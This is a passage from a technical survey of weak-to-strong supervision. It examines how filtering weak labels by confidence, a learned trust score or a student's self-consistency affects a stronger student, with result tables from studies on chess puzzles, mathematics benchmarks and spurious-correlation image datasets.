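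### Training on easy examples with correct labels

Burns and colleagues tested this using correct labels, so that only the difficulty of the training examples varied. They first used chess puzzles from the website Lichess, where each puzzle has an Elo rating based on how often people of different strengths solve it. They fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300, usually 50,000 of them. The fine-tuned models beat the original models on the test puzzles overall, and often improved on puzzles rated well above the cutoff, up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 or above, they did about as well as the original models or slightly worse. The ratings are an imperfect guide to what models find hard, because they reflect human performance on a whole sequence of moves, while the models predicted only the first move.

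The second test used language tasks and defined an example's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that got it right, provided every larger model did too. Every training set had the same number of examples. Accuracy on a fixed test set generally rose as the training set included harder examples, although small models got worse once the examples were too hard for them to fit. Large models often did well even after training on easy examples, so the harm from losing the hard ones varied. But a filter that removes every wrong label can still leave a worse training set than one that includes correctly labeled hard examples.

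Other studies disagree about how large this cost is. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much of the benefit of training on hard questions a model gets from training on easy ones:

(accuracy after easy training − accuracy before training) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy before training)

All three accuracies are for hard test questions. The result for Llama 2 70B was usually between 70% and 100% on four question-answering datasets, with at most 160 training examples. It was lower when the difficulty gap was very large. For college science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples in the prompt and 57% with third-grade examples.

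Hase and colleagues also compared training on easy questions with 10% of the labels wrong to training on hard questions with 20% wrong, which resembles the choice a filter makes. Training on the easy questions gave better results on hard ones.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) were less optimistic in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They estimated the difficulty of each question from the answers of thousands of language models, sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels, and trained models on one level at a time. The models improved most on neighbouring levels and less on more distant ones, where they sometimes did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, a model trained on the easiest level did well on nearby levels, but its performance fell quickly from the sixth level up.

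The two studies may disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade, which Kordi and colleagues found had little correlation with what is hard for models. A filter based on a model's confidence removes questions that are hard for that model, so the less optimistic results may be the better guide. The more optimistic results may suit a human supervisor, whose doubts are more likely to match what humans find hard. However, Kordi and colleagues' test is harsher than most filters, which leave a wider range of questions than a single tenth.

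Whether removing hard examples helps also depends on the amount of training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models on mathematics problems with worked solutions and measured difficulty by solution length. Removing the hardest 10% of the problems helped when the training set was small and hurt when it was large. Their explanation is that a model learns little from a small number of hard examples, but a model trained on easy ones has to extrapolate further at test time.

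This complicates the case for strict filtering of large datasets. Discarding labels does the least harm when data is plentiful, but that is also when hard examples are most valuable.

### Wrong answers to hard questions can still be useful

A filter also assumes that a wrong label is worse than no label, which may not be true when the label is a long worked solution. In *Guiding Through Complexity*, He, Yin and Peng (2024) trained Llama 3 8B either on hard mathematics problems with many wrong solutions or on easier subproblems taken from them. Training on the hard problems gave better results on five benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model trained on them scored about 11 points higher even when 90% of their solutions had wrong final answers, compared with 10% of the subproblem solutions.

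A solution with a wrong final answer can contain mostly correct steps. When He and colleagues trained students on solutions from two models, both with wrong final answers about 90% of the time, the students' accuracy on MATH differed by 12 points. The solutions with more faulty steps produced the worse student, which also did worse than one trained on subproblems. A filter that checks only the final answer can't distinguish a small arithmetic mistake from a solution that makes no sense. The effect of faulty steps probably doesn't extend to yes-or-no labels, which have no steps to learn from.

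### How a student can learn about excluded examples

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived conditions under which a student can do well on examples outside its training set. They distinguish pseudolabel correction, in which the student gets examples right despite wrong weak labels, from coverage expansion, in which the student does well on examples that have no weak label, such as those a filter removed.

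One example is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". It leaves reviews with neither word unlabelled. A student that only weighs individual words could fit these labels perfectly using just those two words, but it would then have to guess on the unlabelled reviews. A student that uses a pretrained representation of each review's meaning might learn to recognise sentiment in general.

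The argument for coverage expansion relies on neighbours, which are examples similar enough that they should have the same answer, such as paraphrases.

1. Suppose the student usually gives neighbouring examples the same answer. If it gets an excluded review wrong, it will also get most of that review's paraphrases wrong.
2. Suppose many of those paraphrases are in the training set with correct labels. The student's mistakes on excluded reviews then force it to disagree with its training labels.
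3. A student that fits its training labels well can therefore make few mistakes on the excluded reviews.

In the simplest case, where the retained labels are all correct and the student always treats neighbours alike, the theorem reduces to roughly this:

error on excluded examples ≤ disagreement with training labels / c

The number c measures how well the training set surrounds the excluded examples. If the student's mistakes cover a share u of the excluded examples, the neighbours of those mistakes must make up at least a share c × u of the training set. Groups of mistakes too small to meet this condition can add a little error. Ignoring this extra error, a student that disagrees with 5% of its training labels has an error rate of at most 10% on excluded examples when c is 0.5. When c is 0.1, the limit is 50%, the error rate of random guessing on a yes-or-no task.

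Lang and colleagues tested the film-review rule with a linear classifier on pretrained representations. The table gives the student's highest error rate across five training runs.

| True sentiment | Wrong weak labels | Student's errors on labelled reviews | Student's errors on unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the wrong labels on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones. It did much better than chance on unlabelled reviews of both kinds.

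A confidence filter is a harder case than this rule. Reviews without "incredible" or "horrible" are not necessarily more difficult, so they probably have many labelled neighbours. The neighbours of a hard question are likely to be hard too, and the filter will have removed many of them. A strict cutoff could therefore make c very small where the student most needs help.

### Returning the discarded questions

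Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, tried to recover the hard questions with a second round of labelling.

1. The weak supervisor answers each question ten times, with step-by-step reasoning. The most common answer becomes the label, and agreement among the answers is the confidence score.
2. The strong model trains on the labels that pass a cutoff.
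3. This student answers the discarded questions several times, and a second filter keeps the answers on which it agrees with itself.
4. A fresh copy of the strong model trains on both sets of retained answers.

The experiments tested the method on GSM8K, with 7,000 training questions, and on MATH, with 6,000. The supervisors were the chat versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and DeepSeek with 7 billion, and the students had 70 and 67 billion. The table shows accuracy with the best cutoffs.

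| Dataset and models | Supervisor | No filter | First round | Second round | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 80.4% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek | 48.4% | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 75.7% |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 23.8% | 27.2% | 34.4% | 35.2% | 33.2% |
| MATH, DeepSeek | 11.4% | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% | 19.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the first filter. The second round added 0.6 to 1.8 points, and on MATH, which had only 500 test questions, that meant three or four more correct answers. Choosing the cutoffs by test accuracy also makes the gains look larger. In a further test on 5,000 MATH questions, the DeepSeek student's accuracy rose from 20.0% after the first round to 21.3% with one of the second-round cutoffs. On SciQ, where the labels were yes or no, the second round added only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

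Making the first filter too strict hurt the students, even though the weak labels became more accurate with every increase in the cutoff. On MATH, the Llama student improved until the cutoff reached 70% agreement. When trained only on unanimous answers, its accuracy fell to 22.6%, below its supervisor's. The DeepSeek student did best with a cutoff of 30%, and from 60% upward it did worse than with no filter.

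Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of hard and unusual questions. As the cutoff rose, the average difficulty of the retained MATH questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability questions fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. (Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that a learned trust score can also favour easier questions.) But a stricter cutoff also leaves fewer questions, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of difficulty from that of training on less data.

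### Whether the student's confident errors return

The second filter, like any filter based on agreement, keeps the student's consistent mistakes, some of which may come from the supervisor. If the supervisor confidently misapplies a probability rule on easy questions, those labels pass the first filter. The student may learn the same mistake, repeat it consistently on the harder questions that the supervisor was unsure about, and so add new wrong labels in the second round.

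In the example of 10,000 questions, the first filter discarded 3,600 hard ones. Suppose the student gets 60% of these right, and the second filter keeps 70% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. That returns 1,944 hard questions, 22% of them with wrong labels. Hard questions now make up about 30% of the training set, and 27% of their labels are wrong, compared with 50% in the original data. This is a clear improvement if the remaining errors are scattered, but less so if they share a pattern the student has already learned.

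There is some evidence that the second filter matters. Shi and colleagues found that on GSM8K, adding only the Llama student's consistent answers raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points, depending on the first cutoff, while adding all its answers lowered accuracy by up to 1.2 points or made no difference. The answers that passed the filter therefore helped on balance, but we can't tell from test accuracy how many were wrong or whether the errors came from the supervisor. Both benchmarks have correct answers, so comparing the returned answers with them would settle this.

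A third round with the DeepSeek models raised accuracy from 72.9% to 73.8% on GSM8K and from 21.8% to 22.4% on MATH. Each extra round relies on the student's own consistency, so it could also reinforce a confident mistake from an earlier one. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) instead proposes training a separate evaluator on easy tasks, where human supervision is reliable, and then using it to judge another model's answers to hard ones. This avoids relying on the student's self-consistency, but the evaluator's judgement still has to generalize from easy questions to hard ones.

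### When the supervisor doesn't know that it is failing

A supervisor can also be fully confident in its wrong answers to hard questions. Burns and colleagues give two sample chess puzzles. The solution to the easy one, rated 695, is to capture a rook with the queen, while the solution to the hard one, rated 2253, is a queen move that captures nothing. A supervisor that always looked for a capture could get the easy puzzle right and the hard one wrong with equal confidence.

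The table compares this kind of supervisor with one whose confidence scores reflect its limits. Both answer the same 10,000 questions. They are as accurate as each other on the easy questions and on the hard ones, and the filter keeps 5,800 labels from each. The first supervisor's confidence scores fall in the same range on easy and hard questions, whether its answers are right or wrong.

| | Before filtering | Knows when it is failing | Doesn't know |
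|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels overall | 21% | 5% | 21% |
| Hard questions in the training set | 40% | 7% | 40% |
| Wrong labels among hard questions | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the last column, the filter removes 4,200 labels and improves nothing. The training set still contains 2,320 hard questions, but half of their labels are wrong, so the student sees hard questions without learning how to answer them. If the supervisor were wrong on most of the hard questions, the student would learn the wrong answers.

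The methods for recovering hard questions don't help here either. Shi and colleagues' second round gives new answers only to discarded questions, so the 2,320 hard questions that passed the filter keep their original labels. Lang and colleagues' theorems assume that the supervisor is right on more than half of the labelled examples in each class. The classes can be divided into smaller groups, but the assumption would then fail for a group of hard questions that the supervisor mostly gets wrong.

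Training also favors imitating this supervisor more strongly. A student that learned the supervisor's method would match every training label, while one that answered correctly would disagree with 21% of them. When the supervisor is less confident on the examples it gets wrong, a correct student would disagree with only 5% of the retained labels, so its pretrained knowledge is more likely to outweigh the supervisor's mistakes.

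## When the supervisor relies on a misleading cue

A supervisor can be confidently wrong because it has learned a shortcut, as with the classifier that calls white dogs cats. The shortcut relies on a cue that usually goes with the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it, which researchers call a spurious correlation.

The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds placed on land or water backgrounds, where the task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2026) used a training set with the following mix.

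| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbird** | 1,057 | 56 |
| **Landbird** | 184 | 3,498 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these pictures, but on 50% of a test set with equal numbers in all four groups. All of its mistakes would be on the minority, the birds on the "wrong" background. It would also be as confident about a duck in a forest as about a woodpecker in one, because the background is equally clear in both.

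### The minority's share of the data

Liu, Dong and Lei ask when a student improves on a supervisor trained on data like this. Their answer depends on the minority's share of the correctly labelled examples that trained the supervisor (s) and its share of the unlabelled examples that the supervisor labels for the student (u).

The theory uses linear regression on pretrained features. Some features describe the object itself and fully determine the answer, while others describe whether the example is typical, such as whether a bird appears on its usual background. Both the supervisor and the student could represent the truth, but the supervisor makes mistakes because it learns from a limited number of noisy labels and its features mix the bird with the background.

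In the simplest case, the student has plenty of weak labels and encodes the groups in a way that is unrelated to the supervisor's. Apart from a shared constant, the errors are then:

supervisor's error = k + D(t − s)²

student's error = 1 + D(u − s)²

Here t is the minority's share of the test data, k is the number of dimensions the supervisor uses to encode the groups (at least 2), and D measures how far apart the groups lie in the supervisor's features. The student's gain therefore shrinks as the squared difference between u and s grows. The table shows four cases with k = 2, D = 20 and a balanced test set (t = 50%).

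| Minority share, supervisor's training data | Minority share, unlabelled data | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 5% | 6.05 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 50% | 6.05 | 5.05 |

In the second row, the student performs worse than its supervisor, and more weak labels would not help. The last two rows show a more surprising result. Balancing the unlabelled data removes most of the student's gain if the supervisor learned from imbalanced data.

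This happens because the supervisor's predictions are most reliable on a mix of examples like the one it trained on, just as a line fitted to scattered points is most reliable near their average. If the student encodes the groups more like its supervisor does, the best mix can move away from the supervisor's. In one simulation with s at 10%, the best u rose from 10% to 34% as the groups became more distinct in the student's features.

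In this theory, all of the supervisor's errors come from noise in its training labels, so a supervisor trained on enough noise-free labels would make no mistakes, however few minority examples it had seen. The theory therefore leaves out the worst kind of shortcut, where the supervisor cannot detect the bird at all. More data does not correct this kind of blind spot, which Wu and colleagues analysed.

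### Tests on four image datasets

Liu, Dong and Lei tested the theory on ten supervisor–student pairs drawn from five pretrained vision models. They froze each model's features and trained only its final classification layer, which is close to the theory's linear setting. Their datasets included BFFHQ, a set of face photographs, and BG-COCO, which they made by pairing cats with indoor scenes and dogs with outdoor ones.

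For each dataset, they fixed the supervisor's training mix and varied the mix of the unlabelled data. The theory predicts that a larger minority share in the unlabelled data helps when the supervisor trained on balanced data and hurts when it trained on imbalanced data. The last two columns show in how many of the ten pairs the student's gain in average accuracy over its supervisor moved in the predicted direction.

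| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Minority share in imbalanced data | Balanced supervisor: gain rose | Imbalanced supervisor: gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 5% | 10 | 7 |
| BFFHQ | Young or old | Gender | 0.5% | 10 | 8 |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 5% | 9 | 8 |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object | Background | 0% | 7 | 9 |

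The direction was right in 68 of 80 cases. The cases are not independent, because the same five models appear in all of them, but the pattern also held for worst-group accuracy on the three datasets with clearly defined groups.

### Retraining on the student's confident examples

Liu, Dong and Lei then propose the same remedy for the two settings in which the mixes differ most. In one, the supervisor trained on balanced data and the unlabelled data is imbalanced. In the other, the reverse is true.

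1. Train the student on all the weak labels, as usual.
2. Rank the examples by the student's confidence in its own predictions, and keep a fraction p of them, such as the top 40%.
3. Retrain the student on the supervisor's original labels for these examples, with a loss that penalises strong disagreement less harshly than the standard one.

The loss in step 3 is generalized cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) introduced in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. If P is the probability that the student gives to the weak label, the loss is:

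loss = (1 − P^q) / q

The setting q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula becomes the standard cross-entropy loss, −log P. At q = 1, it is 1 − P.

| Student's probability for the weak label | Standard loss (q near 0) | q = 0.7 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.37 | 0.99 |

With the standard loss, a label to which the student assigns a probability near zero produces a very large gradient. A higher q shrinks that gradient, which makes it easier for the student to avoid learning a wrong label but also slows its learning from correct labels on difficult examples. Zhang and Sabuncu found that q = 0.7 was a good compromise.

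Zhang and Sabuncu's analysis assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, but the errors of a supervisor that relies on a shortcut also depend on the individual input. Even under that assumption, results varied with the type of noise. When 40% of the labels on CIFAR-10 were random, their loss raised accuracy from 81.9% to 87.1%. When 40% of the labels in some classes were wrong in a consistent way, such as deer labelled as horses, it lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 76.7%. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that the network became falsely confident in the wrong labels because the classes were similar. On CIFAR-100, the loss helped with both kinds of noise.

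Another reason to doubt this choice is that *Learning from Failure* (2020) uses the same loss to make a network more biased on purpose, so that a second network can concentrate on the examples the first one struggles with. According to *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022), which included BFFHQ among its datasets, the loss amplifies bias because it emphasises easy examples, which are the ones that fit the shortcut. Liu, Dong and Lei reply that the loss has a different role when the labels come from a weak supervisor and the student sees only a confident subset. Their results support this, since replacing the loss with the standard one lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.5 to 5.2 points on average, depending on the dataset and setting.

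### What the retraining achieved

Retraining beat ordinary weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 comparisons of average accuracy. The comparisons covered different datasets and settings but only ten distinct model pairs. The three failures all involved the vision model MAE and a supervisor trained on imbalanced data.

Across both settings, average accuracy rose by a mean relative gain of 7.0% on Waterbirds, 4.3% on BFFHQ, 7.5% on BG-COCO and 11.7% on ImageNet-9. A relative gain of 10% would raise an accuracy of 60% to 66%. For the worst group, the mean relative gains were 21.1% on Waterbirds, 3.8% on BFFHQ and 7.7% on BG-COCO. The table separates the two settings, and its last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy the student lost by retraining on all the examples instead of only the confident ones.

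| Dataset | Supervisor's training data | Relative gain, average | Relative gain, worst group | Loss without selection, average | Loss without selection, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Balanced | 6.3% | 10.1% | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Waterbirds | Imbalanced | 7.7% | 32.2% | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| BFFHQ | Balanced | 5.5% | 4.1% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| BFFHQ | Imbalanced | 3.1% | 3.6% | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| BG-COCO | Balanced | 10.5% | 11.8% | 5.0 | 6.3 |
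| BG-COCO | Imbalanced | 4.5% | 3.7% | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNet-9 | Balanced | 12.2% | – | 4.5 | – |
| ImageNet-9 | Imbalanced | 11.2% | – | 5.1 | – |

Selection helped in every case, even though it left less training data. When the supervisor had trained on imbalanced data, selection helped far more than changing the loss, which added only 0.5 to 1 point of average accuracy. On Waterbirds, the full method also beat Burns and colleagues' confidence loss in both settings.

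The method needs no group labels for training, but it has settings to tune. Liu, Dong and Lei chose p and q by grid search, and the only validation data they describe is a fifth of the balanced test set, or about 360 correctly labelled pictures for Waterbirds. Someone who didn't know what the misleading cue was could not build such a balanced set. Liu, Dong and Lei also restricted p to 60% or less when the supervisor had trained on imbalanced data, which assumes some knowledge of the problem.

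### A filter that discards the minority

The method works partly by removing minority examples. When the supervisor had trained on imbalanced data and the unlabelled data was balanced, the examples the student was most confident about were almost all from the majority, and nearly all of their labels were correct. Selecting them therefore moved the student's training mix back towards the supervisor's, which should help according to the theory.

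This seems to conflict with Jones and colleagues' finding that withholding low-confidence answers can widen the accuracy gap between groups. But they measured the accuracy of the answers a model keeps, while Liu, Dong and Lei measured how well a student does after training on the kept examples. An illustration with invented numbers shows how both can be right. A supervisor labels 10,000 bird pictures, half of them from the minority, and a filter keeps 4,000.

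| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Majority pictures | 5,000 | 3,950 |
| Wrong labels among them | 100 (2%) | 10 (0.3%) |
| Minority pictures | 5,000 | 50 |
| Wrong labels among them | 2,000 (40%) | 35 (70%) |
| Wrong labels overall | 21% | 1% |

The labels for the minority become much less accurate, as in Jones and colleagues' worst cases. But the number of examples from which the student could learn the shortcut falls from 2,000 to 35.

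The filter also removes nearly all the evidence against the shortcut, keeping only 15 of the 3,000 correct minority labels. The remaining pictures can be classified almost equally well by the bird or by the background, so the student will use whichever its pretrained features make easier to learn. The rise in worst-group accuracy suggests that these students relied more on the bird, but a student whose features made the background more prominent could learn the shortcut even from perfectly labelled data.

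Whether to discard the minority therefore depends on how accurate the supervisor is on it. The student is better off without the minority's labels if most are wrong, but they are worth keeping if most are right, because the minority is the only part of the data that distinguishes the two rules. In the illustration, the supervisor was right on 60% of the minority, so a student with ample data might have done better without the filter.

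Research on choosing training data supports the case for keeping correctly labelled minority examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) argues that misleading features dominate the scores researchers commonly use to select a smaller training set, so a model trained on the selected set can have poor worst-group accuracy. It proposes scoring the difficulty of the misleading feature and the relevant feature separately.

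In the other setting, where the supervisor has trained on balanced data and the minority is already rare, selection still helped on all four datasets. The loss of minority examples cannot explain these gains, because in theory a smaller minority share should hurt here. Liu, Dong and Lei suggest that the student is most confident when all the relevant features are clearly visible, and that training on such examples keeps it from relying on just one. This explanation remains untested because they plotted the makeup of the confident examples only for the first setting.

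Filtering may also make the student less fair. In an appendix, they derive the gap between the student's errors on the majority and the minority. If the two models encode the groups in unrelated ways and the student has a limited number of weak labels, the gap is proportional to 1 − 2u, where u is the minority's share of the unlabelled data. The gap is zero when the data is balanced and grows as the minority's share shrinks, so a filter that discards the minority could lower the average error while widening the gap.

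### Evidence on confidence and groups

The retraining method ranks examples by the student's confidence after the student has seen all the weak labels, whereas confidence filtering usually uses the supervisor's confidence. The paper doesn't compare the two experimentally, so the case for using the supervisor's confidence has to come from studies of how a model's scores differ between groups.

Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a reference that gave the same number of right and wrong answers at every cutoff but spread them across the groups at random. On all five of their datasets, the real classifiers did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group. In the chest X-ray dataset, a model can learn to recognise fluid around the lungs by the tubes that doctors use to drain it. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may be the ones nobody has diagnosed.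 The problem also appeared in the two text datasets, with cues such as negation words.

They also prove a general version of the result. If the worst group's margins have the same bell-like shape as everyone else's but are shifted towards wrong answers, filtering will do no better than the random reference on that group at any cutoff, and usually worse, even if it raises the group's accuracy.

Later work on newer models found that the choice of score matters, but didn't find a score that works everywhere. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested three pretrained models that classify a picture by comparing it with text descriptions. It measured the coverage gap, which is the share of all pictures that pass a cutoff minus the share for the group that passes least often. The two scores tested were the margin between the model's two highest class scores and the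 highest class score alone. The table shows the coverage gap in percentage points on Waterbirds, with a cutoff meant to keep 80% of the pictures.

| Model | Gap with the margin | Gap with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 13.3 | 4.2 |
| LAION's CLIP | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| SigLIP | 15.6 | 6.2 |

For LAION's model, filtering by the margin kept 82% of all pictures but only 60% of the least-covered group. Filtering by the highest score gave more even coverage, but the error rate among the kept pictures was 1.5 to 2.3 points higher. On NICO++, a dataset of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, using the highest score reduced the coverage gap much less and raised the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For OpenAI's model, adding random noise to the margin did at least as well as the highest score on both counts.

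Sahoo and colleagues also changed the backgrounds directly. Moving a bird from land to water, or the reverse, shifted the margin 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as moving it to another background of the same type. Even among correctly classified birds, the margin tended to be lower when the background didn't match the bird. A filter based on the margin would therefore discard correct minority labels as well as wrong ones, much as filtering by the student's confidence did in the retraining experiments.

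This pattern assumes that the supervisor uses both the bird and the background, so that a conflict between them lowers its confidence score. If the supervisor uses only the background, there is no conflict, and the filter would keep the minority examples with their wrong labels. A student trained on all of those labels could also become confident in the shortcut, and then the retraining method's selection step would not remove the wrong labels either.

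A language model's confidence scores can also work better for some groups than others without any obvious shortcut. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), keeping the 20% of answers on which the model Qwen was most confident reduced the error rate from 43.9% to 9.8% in English, but only from 57.0% to 35.4% in Arabic. The filter kept about 32% of the correct answers and 4% of the wrong ones in English, compared with 30% and 12% in Arabic. The questions were different in the two languages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

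### Correcting for groups

If the groups are known, developers can reduce these disparities before or during filtering. Jones and colleagues trained classifiers with group distributionally robust optimization, which minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. These models were about equally accurate across groups, and raising the cutoff then improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset. A weak supervisor trained this way would probably be safer to filter, but the method requires a group label for every training example.

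Another approach, used in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), keeps every group's error rate within the same limit, but groups on which the model makes more mistakes receive fewer answers. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) raises a similar concern about abstention in general, because models tend to be less certain about underrepresented groups. Applying a per-group error limit to weak labels would control the rate of wrong labels for a minority group, but the student would still see few examples from that group.

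## Filtering by signals other than the supervisor's confidence

Three signals can replace the supervisor's confidence score without requiring group labels: a score learned from the supervisor's internal activations, the student's own judgement, and a second supervisor's answers.

### A score learned from the supervisor's activations

Uzunoğlu and colleagues call their score a neural trust function. It is a small neural network that uses the supervisor's activations to estimate the probability that a weak label is correct.

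1. The supervisor answers questions from a source dataset that has correct labels, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. For each answer, they record the activations in the supervisor's last layer at the final token of the answer.
3. They train the small network to predict right or wrong from those activations.
4. The supervisor labels the target dataset, which has no correct labels. The trust function scores every label, and the student trains on the ones with the highest scores.

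The extra computation is small, because the supervisor already produces the activations when it writes its answers.

The trust function works better when the activations include the answer as well as the question. On chess puzzles, it separated right moves from wrong ones with a score of 0.956 when it read the last token of the answer, but 0.744 when it read the last token of the question. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score also rose with the number of labelled puzzles, from 0.759 with 100 to 0.842 with 1,000, 0.890 with 10,000 and 0.956 with 50,000.

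To detect a confident error, a trust function needs supervisor activations that differ between right and wrong answers, and labelled source data that contain errors of that kind. For example, if the activations of the classifier that labels white dogs "cat" encode only colour, the trust function can't tell a white dog from a white cat. If the source data included some white dogs, it could learn that "cat" is often wrong for white animals, and would then give low scores to the white cats too. It would learn that the classifier is always right if the source data included only black dogs and white cats.

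### Results on knowledge questions

The experiments on knowledge questions used MMLU as the source dataset and five other multiple-choice benchmarks as targets. Every method kept the same number of labels. The table shows average accuracy for two of the eight students.

| | Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-8B | OLMo2-1B to OLMo2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 52.6% | 43.1% |
| Student before training | 77.3% | 73.8% |
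| Student trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 83.8% | 74.7% |
| On the most confident labels | 83.8% | 75.1% |
| On the most confident labels, scored with five examples in the prompt | 84.8% | 77.9% |
| On the labels with the highest trust scores | 84.9% | 80.9% |
| On correct labels | 85.2% | 81.2% |

The trust score came within 0.3 points of correct labels in both columns. But the Qwen student was already almost 25 points more accurate than its supervisor before training, so there was little left to gain. Its PGR is about 0.96 with random weak labels and 0.99 with the trust score. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the untrained student's accuracy, which gives 82% and 96%.

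Confidence filtering also did much better when the supervisor saw five example questions before scoring its answers. For the Qwen student, this simple change made confidence filtering nearly as good as filtering by the trust score.

The trust function's own accuracy varied widely across benchmarks. With the Qwen supervisor, it separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA (0.997 to 1.000), but scored 0.851 on SciQ's science questions and 0.761 on SocialIQA, which covers social situations. Trust functions trained and tested on the same benchmark averaged 0.817, compared with 0.921 for the one transferred from MMLU. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the size of the MMLU training set, about 100,000 questions.

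Overlap between the datasets is another possible explanation. MMLU comes with a large file of auxiliary training questions collected from older benchmarks, including ARC and OpenBookQA. If the trust function trained on this file, it may have seen the correct answers to some of the questions it later scored, and a near-perfect result on those benchmarks would be weak evidence of transfer.

SciQ and SocialIQA are therefore the safer test. Across the eight students, the trust score beat plain confidence filtering in 15 of 16 comparisons there, but by only about one point on average. It beat confidence with five examples by about 0.2 points on average. The OLMo student's large gain in the table came mostly from OpenBookQA, where accuracy was 78.8% with the trust score and 55.4% with plain confidence.

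### Results on mathematics and chess

For mathematics, the students trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that matched the weak label. For chess, they trained on 50,000 puzzles, each labelled with the supervisor's move.

| Task and models | Supervisor | Random weak labels | Most confident | Highest trust | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B | 4.3% | 19.6% | 20.7% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
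| AIME, Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-8B | 4.3% | 26.0% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| MATH, Gemma 3 1B to Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 43.0% | 41.3% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Chess, Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-4B | 6.9% | 27.0% | 36.9% | 35.4% | 36.3% |
| Chess, Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess, OLMo2-1B to OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 40.7% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

The results on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, are difficult to interpret. About 31% of the labels that the trust function selected from the smallest Qwen supervisor were wrong, yet students trained on them did nearly as well as those trained on correct labels. Earlier research had found that Qwen models can improve under this kind of training even when the rewards are spurious, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues repeated the test with a Llama student, which is less prone to the problem. The Llama student scored 45.8% before training.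 Random and confidence-filtered labels both lowered its score, while labels selected by the trust function raised it by more than five points. This is the strongest result for the trust function, because the choice of labels clearly affected the student's score and the supervisor's confidence was a poor indicator of which labels to use.

On chess, confidence slightly beat both the trust score and correct labels for the Qwen3-4B student, and matched correct labels for the Qwen3-1.7B student. This fits the finding by Burns and colleagues that thresholding helps most when the weak labels are bad, since the Qwen supervisor solved only 6.9% of the puzzles. With the OLMo supervisor, no filter came within ten points of correct labels for the two larger students.

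Some students trained on labels selected by the trust score did better than students trained on correct labels, so the selection must change something besides the error rate. To test whether the score's preference for easier puzzles explained the gains, Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew random weak labels with the same mix of puzzle ratings as the trust function's selection.

| Qwen3 student | Random weak labels | Random, same difficulty as the trust selection | Highest trust |
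|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 22.1% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| 4B | 27.0% | 29.7% | 35.4% |
| 8B | 33.7% | 32.7% | 38.0% |
| 14B | 38.1% | 35.9% | 44.1% |

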